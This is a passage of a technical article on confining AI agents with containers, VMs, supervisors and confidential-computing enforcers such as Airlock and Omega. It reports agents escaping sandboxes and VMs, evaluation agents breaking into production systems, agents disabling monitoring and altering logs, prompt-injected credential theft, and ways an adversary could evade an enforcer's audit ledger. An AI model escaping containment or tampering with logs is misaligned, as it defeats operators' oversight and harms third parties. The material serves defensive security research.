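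The team then ran malicious and vulnerable servers inside the containers. AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to use a file, command or address outside the manifest. It did not block attacks that stayed within the manifest, including one that told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. A manifest can allow a tool to contact the payment service but cannot restrict whom the tool pays.

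AgentBound protects a machine from hostile tools and assumes the agent behaves as intended. The agent launches the containers, so a compromised agent could presumably launch a tool without one. AgentBound therefore helps with the problem of a compromised agent mainly by removing one way for the agent to become compromised.

### A separate supervisor: OpenShell

In the standard form of Nvidia's OpenShell, a broker passes the agent's connection attempts to a separate supervisor, which checks them and adds the credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues describe how the system confines the agent. The broker traps connection attempts with a kernel feature called seccomp and limits which folders the agent can reach with another, Landlock. The supervisor runs in its own container or other runtime. An outer layer blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

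The fence is the most important protection once an agent is compromised. An adversary who disables the broker gains little, because the broker holds no credentials and does not decide which connections to allow, and the only way out is still through the supervisor. The invoice company would meet both conditions for a separate enforcer, since the agent has no usable payment key and no other route to the payment service. But if the agent and the supervisor run in separate containers on one machine, they share a kernel, and an adversary who takes over that kernel can read the supervisor's memory and remove the fence.

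NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* explains why the design puts enforcement outside the agent. Many harnesses now let developers replace core behaviour with plug-ins, and a layer that people are meant to modify is a poor place for a guarantee. NVIDIA also wants the boundary in place before the agent starts, because an agent can decline to call a safeguard that is just another tool. NVIDIA acknowledges that this enforcement can still fail because the policy may be wrong.

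The four systems compare as follows.

| System | Where the check runs | What must work correctly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | Kernel of the agent's machine | Linux kernel, ActPlane's engine | 1.9% on a replayed agent session and 6.5% on compiling Linux, with 32 rules; up to 8.4% with 100 rules |
| ClawLess | eBPF programs, with gVisor around the agent | gVisor, the eBPF programs and the kernel they run in | None reported |
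| AgentBound | Container around each tool | Docker, Linux kernel, language runtimes | Roughly 150–400 ms when a tool starts, then 0.3–0.6 ms per operation |
| OpenShell, standard form | Supervisor outside the sandbox, plus kernel rules on files | Supervisor, and any kernel it shares with the agent | NVIDIA's post gives none |

For most agents, the measured overhead is too small to determine the choice of enforcement method. Zheng and colleagues put one model turn at 2 to 10 seconds, which is at least 100,000 times the time ActPlane adds to a tool call.

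### Anthropic's layers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, shows how a large developer combines such layers. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, in a sandbox built from operating system features, with network access off by default. Claude Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge a technical command. It runs code in a full virtual machine and keeps the user's credentials outside it.

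Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly because human approval worked badly. Users accepted about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and they paid less attention as they received more of them. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84 percent. Cowork's virtual machine, however, hid Claude's activity from the security software that companies run on their employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

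Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors dependable, and traced its most consequential failure to a filter that it had written itself. The filter let files be sent from Cowork to an attacker's account because the account was on Anthropic's own service, whose address was approved. In an internal exercise, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft, since the instruction came from the user. Its favorable assessment of the standard isolation software carries some weight because it has run that software at scale, but the assessment predates the escapes of the following summer.

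### Escapes through flaws in the isolating software

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 18 tasks in which an agent in a container tries to read a file outside it. The designers planted a known weakness in each task, either a misconfiguration or an old flaw in the container software or the kernel. They ran the tasks inside virtual machines so that an agent that escaped its container would still be confined. At first, no model solved any task at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Soon after publication, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts.

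The later models had a text budget 40 times as large, so better models do not account for the whole improvement. The agents also knew that their goal was to escape, and nobody was monitoring them. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can do with a poorly maintained container, not how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained one. Such containers are common, though, and many of the early runs cost only about a dollar each. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat Docker alone as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside.

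Hypervisors have failed too. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, an August 2026 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a standard virtual machine three times but did not escape from Firecracker. Firecracker runs small virtual machines, and its designers deliberately limited its features to reduce the amount of code that a guest can attack.

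Three is a slight overcount, because the first attempt crashed the host before it was complete. That attempt used a flaw that developers had disclosed a few weeks earlier, and the second escape also used flaws that had fixes. For the third, the tester had rebuilt the virtual machine software from its latest source code, and the model found several unreported flaws.

These results come from one tester using one model and one computer, which ran an old Linux distribution with some processor protections switched off. The test shows that such escapes are possible but doesn't give a rate, because the tester changed the set-up after each success and never repeated a trial under fixed conditions. The Firecracker result needs the same caution, because the model crashed that machine too and Trail of Bits thinks it might have escaped with more time. Other research doesn't supply a rate either. *The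 Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, groups the container benchmark with five other papers, but these include tests of different things, such as whether an agent will run code known to be risky.

The most serious case happened outside any benchmark of escapes. According to OpenAI's technical report, in July 2026 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had no direct internet access but got out through a previously unknown flaw in a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The case bears on where to put a check, because a separate network control still blocked an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, until the agent found a way round through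 the shared service.

These agents ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. The evaluation has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent that pays invoices would rarely work under these conditions, but an operator who relies on isolation wants it to hold in the rare case too.

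For escapes during training, Abdollahi and colleagues cite a review that OpenAI published in October 2026 of the environment in which it trains its models. They add that follow-up audits found agents that had disabled monitoring and altered logs. An agent that can take over a machine could tamper with a permission check on it in the same way.

### Incidents that began with an open route

In several other incidents, the agents did not have to defeat the isolation because someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. OpenAI disclosed a similar case at an outside testing company, where its model attacked a real website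 that it took for part of the exercise. OpenAI says this was not a sophisticated escape. Meta also had such an incident, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

Better hardware would not have prevented these incidents. A TEE can protect an enforcer's memory and rules, but it won't keep an agent off the open internet if the rules allow access. If the operator forgets to route the agent's traffic through the enforcer, the rules have no effect. Attestation could help a little, because a verifier can check that the enforcer started with the expected configuration, but someone still has to write the right configuration and notice any route that bypasses the enforcer. Anthropic's address filter also failed because its policy was too loose, even though the isolation worked.

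The Hugging Face incident involved both a software flaw and an open route. The package service had a vulnerability, but OpenAI had also chosen to let many sandboxes reach the service, which could reach the outside world. Stronger isolation around each sandbox would have left that path in place. To address both problems, OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network control around them, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services.

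Rebuilding an environment around permission checks can take weeks, even though the checks themselves may take only microseconds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, and many other workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment in mid-August. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' actions and reasoning, which uses an estimated amount of computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computing power being monitored.

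### Patching, smaller interfaces and the shared kernel

Trail of Bits concludes from its test that operators should install updates quickly, use virtual machine software with few features, and limit an agent's credentials, network access and running time. The record gives this fairly conventional advice a good deal of support. Each of the three attempts relied on at least one flaw whose fix had not reached the tester's machine. Every weakness that Marchand and colleagues planted was already known, so careful maintenance would have removed it. Firecracker was much harder to attack than the standard virtual machine. Operators can follow the advice today on any computer, and they would need to keep a TEE's software up to date anyway.

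Abdollahi and colleagues think that software isolation leaves too much code within the agent's reach. A standard virtual machine depends on the host's kernel and on the code that imitates disks, screens and network cards. The third escape in the Trail of Bits test combined three unreported flaws in that code with one that Linux developers had already fixed but the tester's distribution had not. A faster update might have prevented the escape but would have left the other three flaws in place. Firecracker removes most of the device code, but it still runs on the Linux kernel, which the model crashed. The 1972 Air Force panel thought an operating system of its day was too large to verify, and Linux is far larger.

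Capable models also shorten the time available for patching. In the Trail of Bits test, the model took about an hour to crash the host using a flaw that had no public exploit. Installing updates once a month was reasonably safe when such work took a skilled person weeks. It is less safe now, and will become even less safe as cheaper models gain these skills.

An operator who distrusts the shared kernel can run the supervisor on a separate physical machine, without a TEE. An agent that takes over its own kernel, or even its own host, still has to attack the supervisor over the network. This setup, with the agent in a minimal virtual machine, is probably the best the invoice company can do with ordinary hardware. It requires a second machine, adds some delay, and means the company has to trust whoever operates that machine. A TEE becomes attractive when the supervisor has to share a computer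 with the agent, as on a laptop, or when the company does not trust the machine's operator.

An enforcer on a separate machine, like one in a TEE, can still be attacked through the requests it has to read from the agent. OpenAI's package service ran outside the agents' sandboxes, but a flaw in how it handled their requests let them escape. The code that reads requests must therefore be small and correct, even if the hardware is perfect.

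## A separate confidential virtual machine for the enforcer: the Airlock prototype

Airlock runs the supervisor in its own confidential VM on the same computer as the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft released the design in November 2026, with a working prototype for Arm CCA. They started from Nvidia's OpenShell, which normally runs the agent and the supervisor in separate containers, and split it across two confidential VMs. The agent's VM contains the agent, its tools and the broker. The enforcer's VM contains the supervisor, the policies, the credentials and a logging service.

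### The adversary and the trusted parts

Airlock is meant to stay secure at level 4, where the adversary controls the kernel of the agent's VM and may have help from the host. Such an adversary can rewrite the broker, forge requests and corrupt any buffer the two VMs share.

Many things must still work correctly, including the processor, its firmware and everything in the enforcer's VM, which contains a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor and the programs that serve files and connections. The user must also have chosen the right policy.

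If all of this works, the agent's file and network operations comply with the policy and leave a record. Abdollahi and colleagues add two fallback guarantees. If the adversary takes over the enforcer's VM, the log entries made before then stay intact. If the agent reaches the network without going through the enforcer, it still has no credentials.

### Shared memory and signals that bypass the host

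A virtual machine normally depends on the host for its disks and network cards. To send data, the guest writes it into memory shared with the host and signals the host to send it. Confidential VMs usually keep this arrangement but encrypt the data they place in shared memory. This protects an honest guest but confines an agent poorly, because a host that colludes with the agent could connect the agent to the internet.

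Airlock therefore links the two VMs through memory that both can use and the host cannot. The technique comes from *CAEC* (2025), an earlier system by several of the same researchers. In Arm CCA, the processor keeps the host out of confidential VMs by recording which "world" owns each page of memory and checking that record on every access. But confidential VMs all belong to the same world, and the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware layer that writes their memory tables, keeps them apart from one another. Changing the RMM is therefore enough to let two VMs share a page, without new hardware.

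Although the design is meant to provide hardware isolation, it relies on software to separate the agent from the enforcer. The processor's ownership records only separate the host from the two VMs. The RMM is far smaller than Linux, but the processor follows whatever tables it writes, so a mistake in the RMM could expose the payment key to the agent.

The VMs also need a way to signal each other when a request is waiting. The host usually delivers such signals as virtual interrupts. In Airlock the RMM delivers them instead, using a processor register that it reserves and hides from the host. The host can't forge a signal, although with the current generation of Arm interrupt controllers it may detect that one is on its way. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the next generation, GICv5, to hide that too.

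### Restricted mode

On top of the shared memory, the agent's VM has two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files. Both reuse existing Linux drivers, so agents such as OpenClaw or Claude Code should run without changes.

The agent's VM then enters what Abdollahi and colleagues call restricted mode. The RMM removes every page of memory that the VM shares with the host and blocks new ones. After that, the only memory through which data can enter or leave the VM is the block it shares with the enforcer. An adversary who later takes over the agent's kernel can't reverse this, because the RMM runs beneath the kernel.

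The VM needs the host's help to start, so it briefly runs without these restrictions. This shouldn't help the agent, because the agent cannot start before the restrictions apply. The agent's VM gets its entire file system, including the agent's program, through the enforcer, and the file device works only once the shared memory is ready.

Restricted mode leaves some links to the host open. When the agent's VM touches certain emulated device registers, the processor still passes control to the host, and a compromised agent could encode data in the values it writes or in their timing. It could also signal through shared caches or other contended hardware. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude these covert channels from their guarantees. This exclusion matters much more for secrets than for payments, because a colluding host might slowly collect the supplier list through these channels, whereas neither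 the host nor the agent has the payment key.

### MICA: rules about which machines may communicate

The rules that create restricted mode come from MICA, an extension to the RMM. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues designed it in *Sharing is caring* (2026) for a somewhat different problem, running confidential data through several programs whose owners do not trust one another. MICA restricts the channels through which a program could leak data. Ordinary attestation identifies the program in each TEE but does not cover those channels, so the customer has to trust every program in the chain. That is unrealistic for an agent that writes new code as it works, since nobody can inspect the code in advance.

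Each VM submits a policy to the RMM. The policy lists the other VMs it may communicate with, the memory it may share with each, and whether each side may read or write. It also covers transitions, when the VM hands control to the host. The RMM can allow a transition, strip information from it, or block it, and it blocks any transition that the policy doesn't mention.

A policy can also limit what other VMs do with the data they receive, for example by requiring that a neighbour share no memory with the host or have no channels beyond those listed. The RMM follows the channels from one VM to the next and checks that the policies at both ends agree. If they conflict, it shuts down the VM that submitted the new policy. If they agree, it opens the channels, and after that nobody can change the policy while the VM is running.

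In Airlock, each VM's policy identifies the other VM by its measurement. If each VM's initial measurement covered its own policy, the two measurements would depend on each other, and nobody could compute either one. To avoid this, Airlock puts only the agent's policy on the kernel's command line, which the initial measurement covers. The user sends the enforcer's policy after launch, and the RMM records it in one of the additional measurements that Arm CCA allows at run time.

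The invoice company can then check a single signed report from the enforcer's VM. The report shows which software that VM started with and which agent VM it is paired with. It also shows that only these two VMs can use the shared memory and that the agent's VM is in restricted mode. The company should check all of this before handing over the payment key.

Al Sadi and colleagues measured the overhead of MICA alone. VMs took 2 to 4 percent longer to boot, and uploading and checking a policy took about 1.5 seconds. A signed report covering two VMs took 246 milliseconds. These are mostly one-time delays, because the RMM does not inspect individual messages once a channel is open.

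Al Sadi and colleagues also described the policy language in Alloy, a tool that searches for cases in which a stated property fails. Alloy can detect when a set of policies leaves a path from some VM to the host, but it doesn't check the code that enforces the policies. That code adds 3,723 lines to the RMM, an increase they put at 7 percent, so the RMM must have had about 53,000 lines before.

### One payment through the two machines

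Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay $320 to the paper supplier. In Airlock, the request takes the following route.

1. The agent tries to open a connection to the payment service. The broker intercepts the attempt and forwards it through the shared memory.
2. The supervisor, in the enforcer's VM, compares the destination with the company's network policy. The policy can also restrict the HTTP method, which distinguishes fetching data from submitting it.
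3. The logging service records the new connection and waits for an outside ledger to confirm the record.
4. The supervisor opens the real connection through a network card that belongs to the enforcer's VM. The host has assigned the card to that VM directly and does not handle the traffic.
5. The agent sends its payment request with a placeholder where the payment key should be. If the policy allows the key for this destination, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key and passes the request on.
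6. The payment service's reply returns to the agent through the shared memory.

An adversary who controls the agent's kernel can skip the broker and write requests straight into the shared memory. This gains nothing by itself, because the supervisor checks every request regardless of where it came from. The supervisor also opens the connection to the broker itself and accepts no incoming connections from the agent's VM. If the adversary copies the placeholder to another machine, it is useless there.

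The real key can still leak through the payment service. Some services repeat parts of a request in their replies, and if the payment service repeated the key, the supervisor would relay it to the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials that work only on one connection, or key pairs whose private half never appears in a request.

Airlock's network policy would not enforce the company's $500 limit. It controls which services the agent can reach and by what method, so an agent allowed to submit data to the payment service could request a payment of any amount to anyone. The company would have to add a rule that checks the payee and the amount. The supervisor is a natural place for this rule because it already has to open the request to insert the key. Abdollahi and colleagues say Airlock can be combined with policies on tool calls, but they did not build this.

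### One file request

File requests follow a similar route. When the agent opens an invoice, the kernel of its VM turns the operation into a message and places it in the shared memory. A policy engine in the enforcer's VM compares the path with a list of folders that the agent may read or write. If the engine allows the request, a file server in the same VM performs it on a disk that the enforcer controls. The server does not follow symbolic links out of the agent's folder, so the agent can't reach the enforcer's own files by creating a link to them.

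OpenShell also restricts file access from inside the sandbox, using the kernel's Landlock feature. Airlock keeps that restriction and sends the same rules to the policy engine. An ordinary agent is checked against the rules twice, and the policy engine's check remains if the adversary disables Landlock.

The second check is weaker than the first in one respect, because its rules depend on which user made each file request, and the agent's kernel supplies that identity. The user's own policy applies to the sandbox's account, while a separate set of built-in rules covers the root processes that run the agent's VM. An adversary who controls the kernel could presumably label its requests as coming from root, and then only the rules for root would apply. This would not open the enforcer's own files, but it could expose others in the agent's file system, so a file that the agent must never read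 is safest if the enforcer doesn't share it.

### The audit ledger

The enforcer's VM also records what the agent does. The log includes every policy the enforcer loads, the decisions on file requests, each connection the agent opens, and each connection that leaves the enforcer's VM. File reads and writes are too frequent to log one by one, so the enforcer summarises them in one record per open file. It records each creation, renaming and deletion separately.

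To make later changes visible, the logging service links the records with hashes. Record *r*(*i*) contains its own number, a description of the event and the hash of the record before it:

*r*(*i*) = (*i*, event, Hash(*r*(*i* − 1)))

If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in record 41. But an adversary who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash so that the forged log is consistent. Airlock therefore sends a summary of the log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service outside the device that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. The service returns a signed receipt. Abdollahi and colleagues call this process anchoring.

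The logging service normally anchors file records in batches every two seconds, and file operations do not wait for it. One test task made 236,000 file requests in a single run. At the ledger's typical response time of 213 milliseconds, waiting for the ledger to respond to each request in turn would have taken about 14 hours.

A new HTTPS connection does have to wait until its record is safe in the ledger, because the enforcer can't get data back once it has left the device. If an adversary later breaks into the enforcer to erase the evidence, the ledger will already hold a record of every HTTPS connection made before the break-in. However, an agent can't open new HTTPS connections when its enforcer can't reach the ledger.

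Unencrypted web requests and DNS queries, which look up the address behind a domain name, do not wait. A company could forbid unencrypted web requests, but most agents need DNS.

The ledger would give the invoice company only part of what an auditor wants. It records when the agent connected to the payment service, but not whom it paid or how much, and the agent could make several payments over one connection. The company would need the payment service's statement for details of the payments themselves.

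### If the enforcer itself falls

An adversary who takes over the enforcer's VM gets the payment key and can ignore the policy. The adversary also gets the key that signs ledger entries, and so can add false records from then on. Abdollahi and colleagues say that records written after the takeover are worthless as evidence.

The earlier history survives in the outside ledger. If the adversary edits the local log, the edited records no longer match the summaries. If the adversary deletes the log, an investigator can still read the copies stored with the summaries. But each ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes, so in a busy period some records don't fit, and the entry gives only a count of them. An adversary could perhaps exploit this by creating thousands of files just before the attack, so that more interesting records are left out of the copy.

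The adversary can also destroy the last few seconds of file records, DNS queries and unencrypted requests that the logging service has not yet anchored. If the adversary stops the log, the gap is detectable because a working enforcer writes a record every ten seconds, even when the agent is idle.

### What attestation can and cannot prove

The first record in each log is the enforcer's attestation report. The report includes the hash of a certificate for the log's signing key and an identifier for the current boot, and every later entry includes the same identifier. This stops an adversary from passing off a forged log by copying a genuine report to the top, because the forged entries would be signed with the wrong key or have the wrong boot identifier.

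Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that receives a request from an agent. The website could verify that an attested enforcer controls the agent under a known policy and that nobody has altered the anchored records. It might then accept bookings that it would refuse from an unknown program.

The website still could not verify that the enforcer is uncompromised, because the initial measurement is taken at launch. If the agent had exploited a flaw in the supervisor to take control of it an hour earlier, that measurement would be the same.

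The website would also learn little about the agent. The initial measurement of the agent's VM covers the kernel and its settings but not the agent's program, which arrives later through the file device, so two quite different agents could have the same measurement. Even a report that identified the agent exactly would not show whether it was honest or why it requested the booking. The log does not include the agent's internal computations, and a forged email can still lead the agent to take an action that the policy permits.

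### Disks that go back in time

A TEE protects memory but not disks. Suppose the enforcer applies the company's daily limit of $2,000 and saves the day's total on disk in case it has to restart. At noon the total is $1,900. A hostile host could stop the enforcer, restore the disk's 9 a.m. contents, and restart it with a total of zero. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the morning's disk was correctly encrypted too. The host might also start two copies of the enforcer from the same disk and let each approve $2,000 of spending.

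Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing*, describe ShieldFS, a file system that detects both tricks. Whenever a program requests a durable save, ShieldFS computes a short cryptographic summary of the disk's state and registers it with a trusted service elsewhere. On restart, it compares the disk with the latest registered summary and stops if they differ. In tests on AMD's confidential VMs, this slowed most workloads by less than 10 percent.

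The enforcer needs similar protection for its own programs. In the Airlock prototype used for timing, the enforcer's main file system is on a disk partition that it opens after launch. If the disk is unprotected, a hostile host could presumably alter the supervisor there without changing the initial measurement. Airlock's security claims about a hostile host therefore depend on disk protection, which most of the tests did not include.

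Abdollahi and colleagues built a version with ShieldFS. Dividing the VMs added little to ShieldFS's overhead, but ShieldFS itself cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. They attribute the slowdown to the test board's lack of hardware support for encryption. The results of Giantsidi and colleagues make that explanation plausible.

### What the separation costs

The performance tests usually compare Airlock with OpenShell running entirely inside one confidential VM. The results therefore measure the overhead of separating the enforcer from the agent, but not that of using a confidential VM in the first place.

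| Test | Comparison | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two VMs | 38.5 µs, through the host | 9.9 µs | −74% |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| 256 KB message and reply | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |
| Socket throughput | Two processes in one VM | 4.1–13.5 Gbit/s | −51% to −70% |
| Latency of a 4 KB direct write | Disk attached to the agent's VM | Disk behind the enforcer | +14% |
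| Latency of a 4 KB write, synced to disk | Disk attached to the agent's VM | Disk behind the enforcer | 2.5 times |
| Mean time per agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Mean time per agent task, with the ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | +11% |

The large drop in socket throughput would rarely matter on this machine, because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, is faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card. It might matter on a server with a much faster card. Slower synced writes are a more practical concern, because databases use them so that transactions survive a power failure. Other file operations were at most 14 percent slower.

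For the task measurements, Abdollahi and colleagues ran the agent OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks from an existing benchmark. Some depend mainly on the disk, some on memory and computation, and some on the network. The team ran each task six times in each configuration. Waiting for the model took over 70 percent of the total time, with or without Airlock.

The 7 percent figure is imprecise because the agent does not take the same steps each time. On the disk tasks, the agent was 4 percent faster with Airlock, probably because it happened to need one step fewer on average. On the network tasks, it needed about two more. Time spent on local work per step is a steadier measure, and it rose by 28 percent, from 1.54 to 1.97 seconds. An agent that uses a faster model, or does more work on its own machine between replies, would therefore slow down by more than 7 percent.

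HTTPS connections account for nearly all the delay the ledger adds. Each new connection waited 259 milliseconds on average, and a task opened about 15 of them, for a total of 3.8 seconds. Logging the file requests added 0.07 seconds per task. A quarter of a second per connection would hardly matter for the invoice agent, but it might for an agent that visits hundreds of websites.

The team measured how long the tasks took but did not score the agent's answers, so the tests don't show whether Airlock caused more tasks to fail.

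### An argument for security, without an attack

The case for Airlock's security rests on its design. Abdollahi and colleagues report no attempt by a person or a model to break out of it, and they have not proved that the code does what the design requires. This is normal for a first prototype, but the container and virtual machine escapes of 2026 show how much flaws in code can matter.

An attacker inside the agent's VM would probably begin with the enforcer code that reads the agent's requests. Airlock has only two devices for the agent to attack, while a standard virtual machine has disks, screens and network cards. But by default the enforcer's kernel processes the messages from the network device, because this was faster than using an ordinary program. A flaw in that part of the kernel could give the attacker control of the whole enforcer and access to the payment key. In the Trail of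 Bits test, a model found several unreported flaws in device code of this general kind.

The team wrote about 8,800 lines of new code for the programs in the enforcer's VM, in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Anderson's third requirement is that an enforcer be small enough to analyse completely. The enforcer's VM doesn't meet it, because those programs run on a full Linux kernel. A smaller operating system would bring the design closer to meeting the requirement.

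An enforcer on a separate physical machine would have to read the same hostile requests, but it would share no caches with the agent and would not depend on the RMM to keep the two apart.

Airlock's guarantees don't cover physical attacks or failures in the processor's own isolation. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude denial of service, since the host can always stop either VM, and misuse of services that the policy allows the agent to reach.

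### From a development board to processors on sale

The timings come from a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board whose processor does not have Arm CCA. The team used *OpenCCA* (Bertschi and Shinde, 2025), which imitates the protected world in software so that researchers can run CCA programs on a board costing about $250. They confirmed that Airlock works by running it on a separate emulator that includes the CCA features but cannot give realistic timings.

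Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware, mainly because newer interrupt controllers could deliver disk and network signals without involving the host. That is reasonable, but the board skips the ownership check that a real CCA processor performs on memory accesses. The net effect will remain uncertain until someone runs Airlock on such a processor.

The paper states that no commercial CCA processor was available at the time of writing, although its conclusion names Nvidia's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt processors as suitable. Customers can now rent both. Vera includes CCA, which its predecessor lacked (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*), and Oracle's cloud made it generally available in October (Roach, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, 2026). Microsoft announced in 2025 that its Cobalt 200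 processor implements CCA. Virtual machines on that processor became generally available in November 2026 (Spcnet.it, *Azure Cobalt 200*, 2026) and are offered in 14 regions (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Arm-Based Cobalt 200 Virtual Machines Reach 14 Regions*, 2026).

A customer who rents one of these processors can start a CCA virtual machine on it only if the cloud provider has enabled the feature and supplied the software. When Microsoft opened the preview of its Cobalt 200 machines earlier in 2026, it advertised memory encryption by default but did not mention confidential VMs. For Vera, NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* lists dozens of changes that a Linux host needs for CCA and that are not yet in the standard kernel.

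Airlock also needs changes to the RMM, which is part of the machine's firmware. A company that rents a virtual machine cannot normally replace the firmware beneath it, so Oracle or Microsoft would have to adopt those changes, and the company would have to accept the modified RMM's measurement as genuine. Both processors are for servers, but Abdollahi and colleagues also intend Airlock for laptops and phones.

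Airlock does not yet run on AMD or Intel processors, which have supported confidential VMs for longer. Arm's RMM can be extended, but AMD and Intel control the corresponding firmware on their processors, so a port would need their cooperation. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel's TDX could support the shared memory and the signals, but expect more difficulty with AMD's SEV-SNP. As alternatives, they suggest running the enforcer at a higher privilege level within the agent's own confidential VM or moving it to a programmable network card.

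## Other hardware placements: privilege levels, enclaves that hold keys, and network processors

There are other ways to isolate a permission check from an agent in hardware besides running it in a second confidential VM. A university team has built part of a system that uses privilege levels inside one confidential VM, and NVIDIA offers enforcement on a network card. A company could also use an enclave that does nothing except hold the payment key and sign permitted payments.

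### Privilege levels inside one virtual machine

AMD's SEV-SNP can divide a confidential VM into four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0, the most privileged. The processor keeps a table that records the owner of each page of memory and what each VMPL may do with the page. Software at VMPL-0 can therefore deny less privileged software, including a kernel, access to a page.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use VMPLs in the design of Omega, a platform that runs many agents in one confidential VM:

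- VMPL-0 holds a small monitor, which sets the memory permissions and records measurements of the software that loads after it.
- VMPL-1 holds a Linux-based platform and an orchestrator. They start the agents, apply the policies and handle all outside communication.
- VMPL-2 holds the agents and the program that runs the language model.

An agent at VMPL-2 has its own address space but no direct access to a disk or a network. To pay the paper supplier, the invoice agent hands the orchestrator a tool request, and the orchestrator compares its fields with the policy. In a slightly simplified form of Omega's policy language, the company's rule would be:

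allow :- functionIs("pay") ∧ isInList(payee, listed_payees) ∧ le(amount, 500)

Here le means "less than or equal to". Unlike Airlock's network policy, the orchestrator can enforce the $500 limit, because it receives the request before it is encrypted. The language can also limit how often an agent calls a function. A limit of four calls a day would be a crude version of the daily limit, since four payments of at most $500 can't exceed $2,000.

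Omega protects the permission check from a compromised kernel less well than Airlock does. Airlock gives the agent its own kernel and is designed to keep the check safe even if that kernel is compromised. An Omega agent has no kernel of its own, and the Linux kernel that serves it runs at VMPL-1, alongside the policy engine. An adversary who took over that kernel would also control the check. Omega's agents also share VMPL-2, where the platform separates them with page tables, so a software bug could expose one agent's data to another.

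Other ways of dividing a confidential VM would give the agent a separate kernel. Hecate, a 2022 design by Ge, Kuo and Cui, puts a small hypervisor at VMPL-0 and runs an ordinary operating system at a less privileged level. Intel's TD partitioning lets a TDX guest act as the hypervisor for up to three smaller virtual machines within the same protected VM. In either case, an enforcer could run in the more privileged part, and the agent and its kernel in the less privileged part. VeriSMo, a 2024 system from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, is a security module for VMPL-0 with a machine-checked proof that its code meets a specification. The proof brings VeriSMo closer than Omega to Anderson's third requirement, that people can verify the enforcer completely, but it would not cover a policy engine added later. None of these projects set out to constrain AI agents.

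### Attestation after the agent has started

Omega's attestation covers the agent, the model, the policy and each request, whereas Airlock's launch measurement leaves out the agent's program. Measuring everything for every request would be slow, because attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. It measures the fixed parts once and stores the results. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, which takes about 200 milliseconds, and reports these measurements with the stored ones.

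The attestation extends to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. An ordinary confidential VM doesn't protect GPU memory, so a hostile host could read the prompts there. Omega uses the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100, in which the GPU proves its identity and encrypts its traffic with the VM. This reduced the model's throughput by less than 3 percent. The confidential mode protects the agent from the host but doesn't restrict what the agent does.

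Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a valid report can only come from a genuine Omega instance that computed the result. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works and covers the protocol rather than the code.

Bodea and colleagues make a more doubtful assumption in their threat model, which is that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it. They do not try to defend against its later compromise. This assumption is more reasonable for some components than for others.

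A model's measurement is a hash of its weights, so it does not change when the model reads a forged invoice and proposes a bad payment. An agent may also write and run a script that did not exist when Omega measured the agent. Attesting a tool has similar limits, since a genuine, attested mail tool would still deliver the forged invoice. Bodea and colleagues list tool attestation as the defence against poisoned tools, whose descriptions contain hidden instructions, but they did not test this attack.

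Omega confines agents to VMPL-2 whether or not they behave as measured, and Bodea and colleagues explicitly present this as a barrier against compromised agents. The assumption that code behaves as measured matters more at VMPL-1, where the platform and orchestrator must read whatever a hostile agent sends. A flaw there could give the agent control of the policy engine and of the part of Omega that logs the agents' actions. Airlock's external ledger is meant for this situation.

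### The case against one VM per agent

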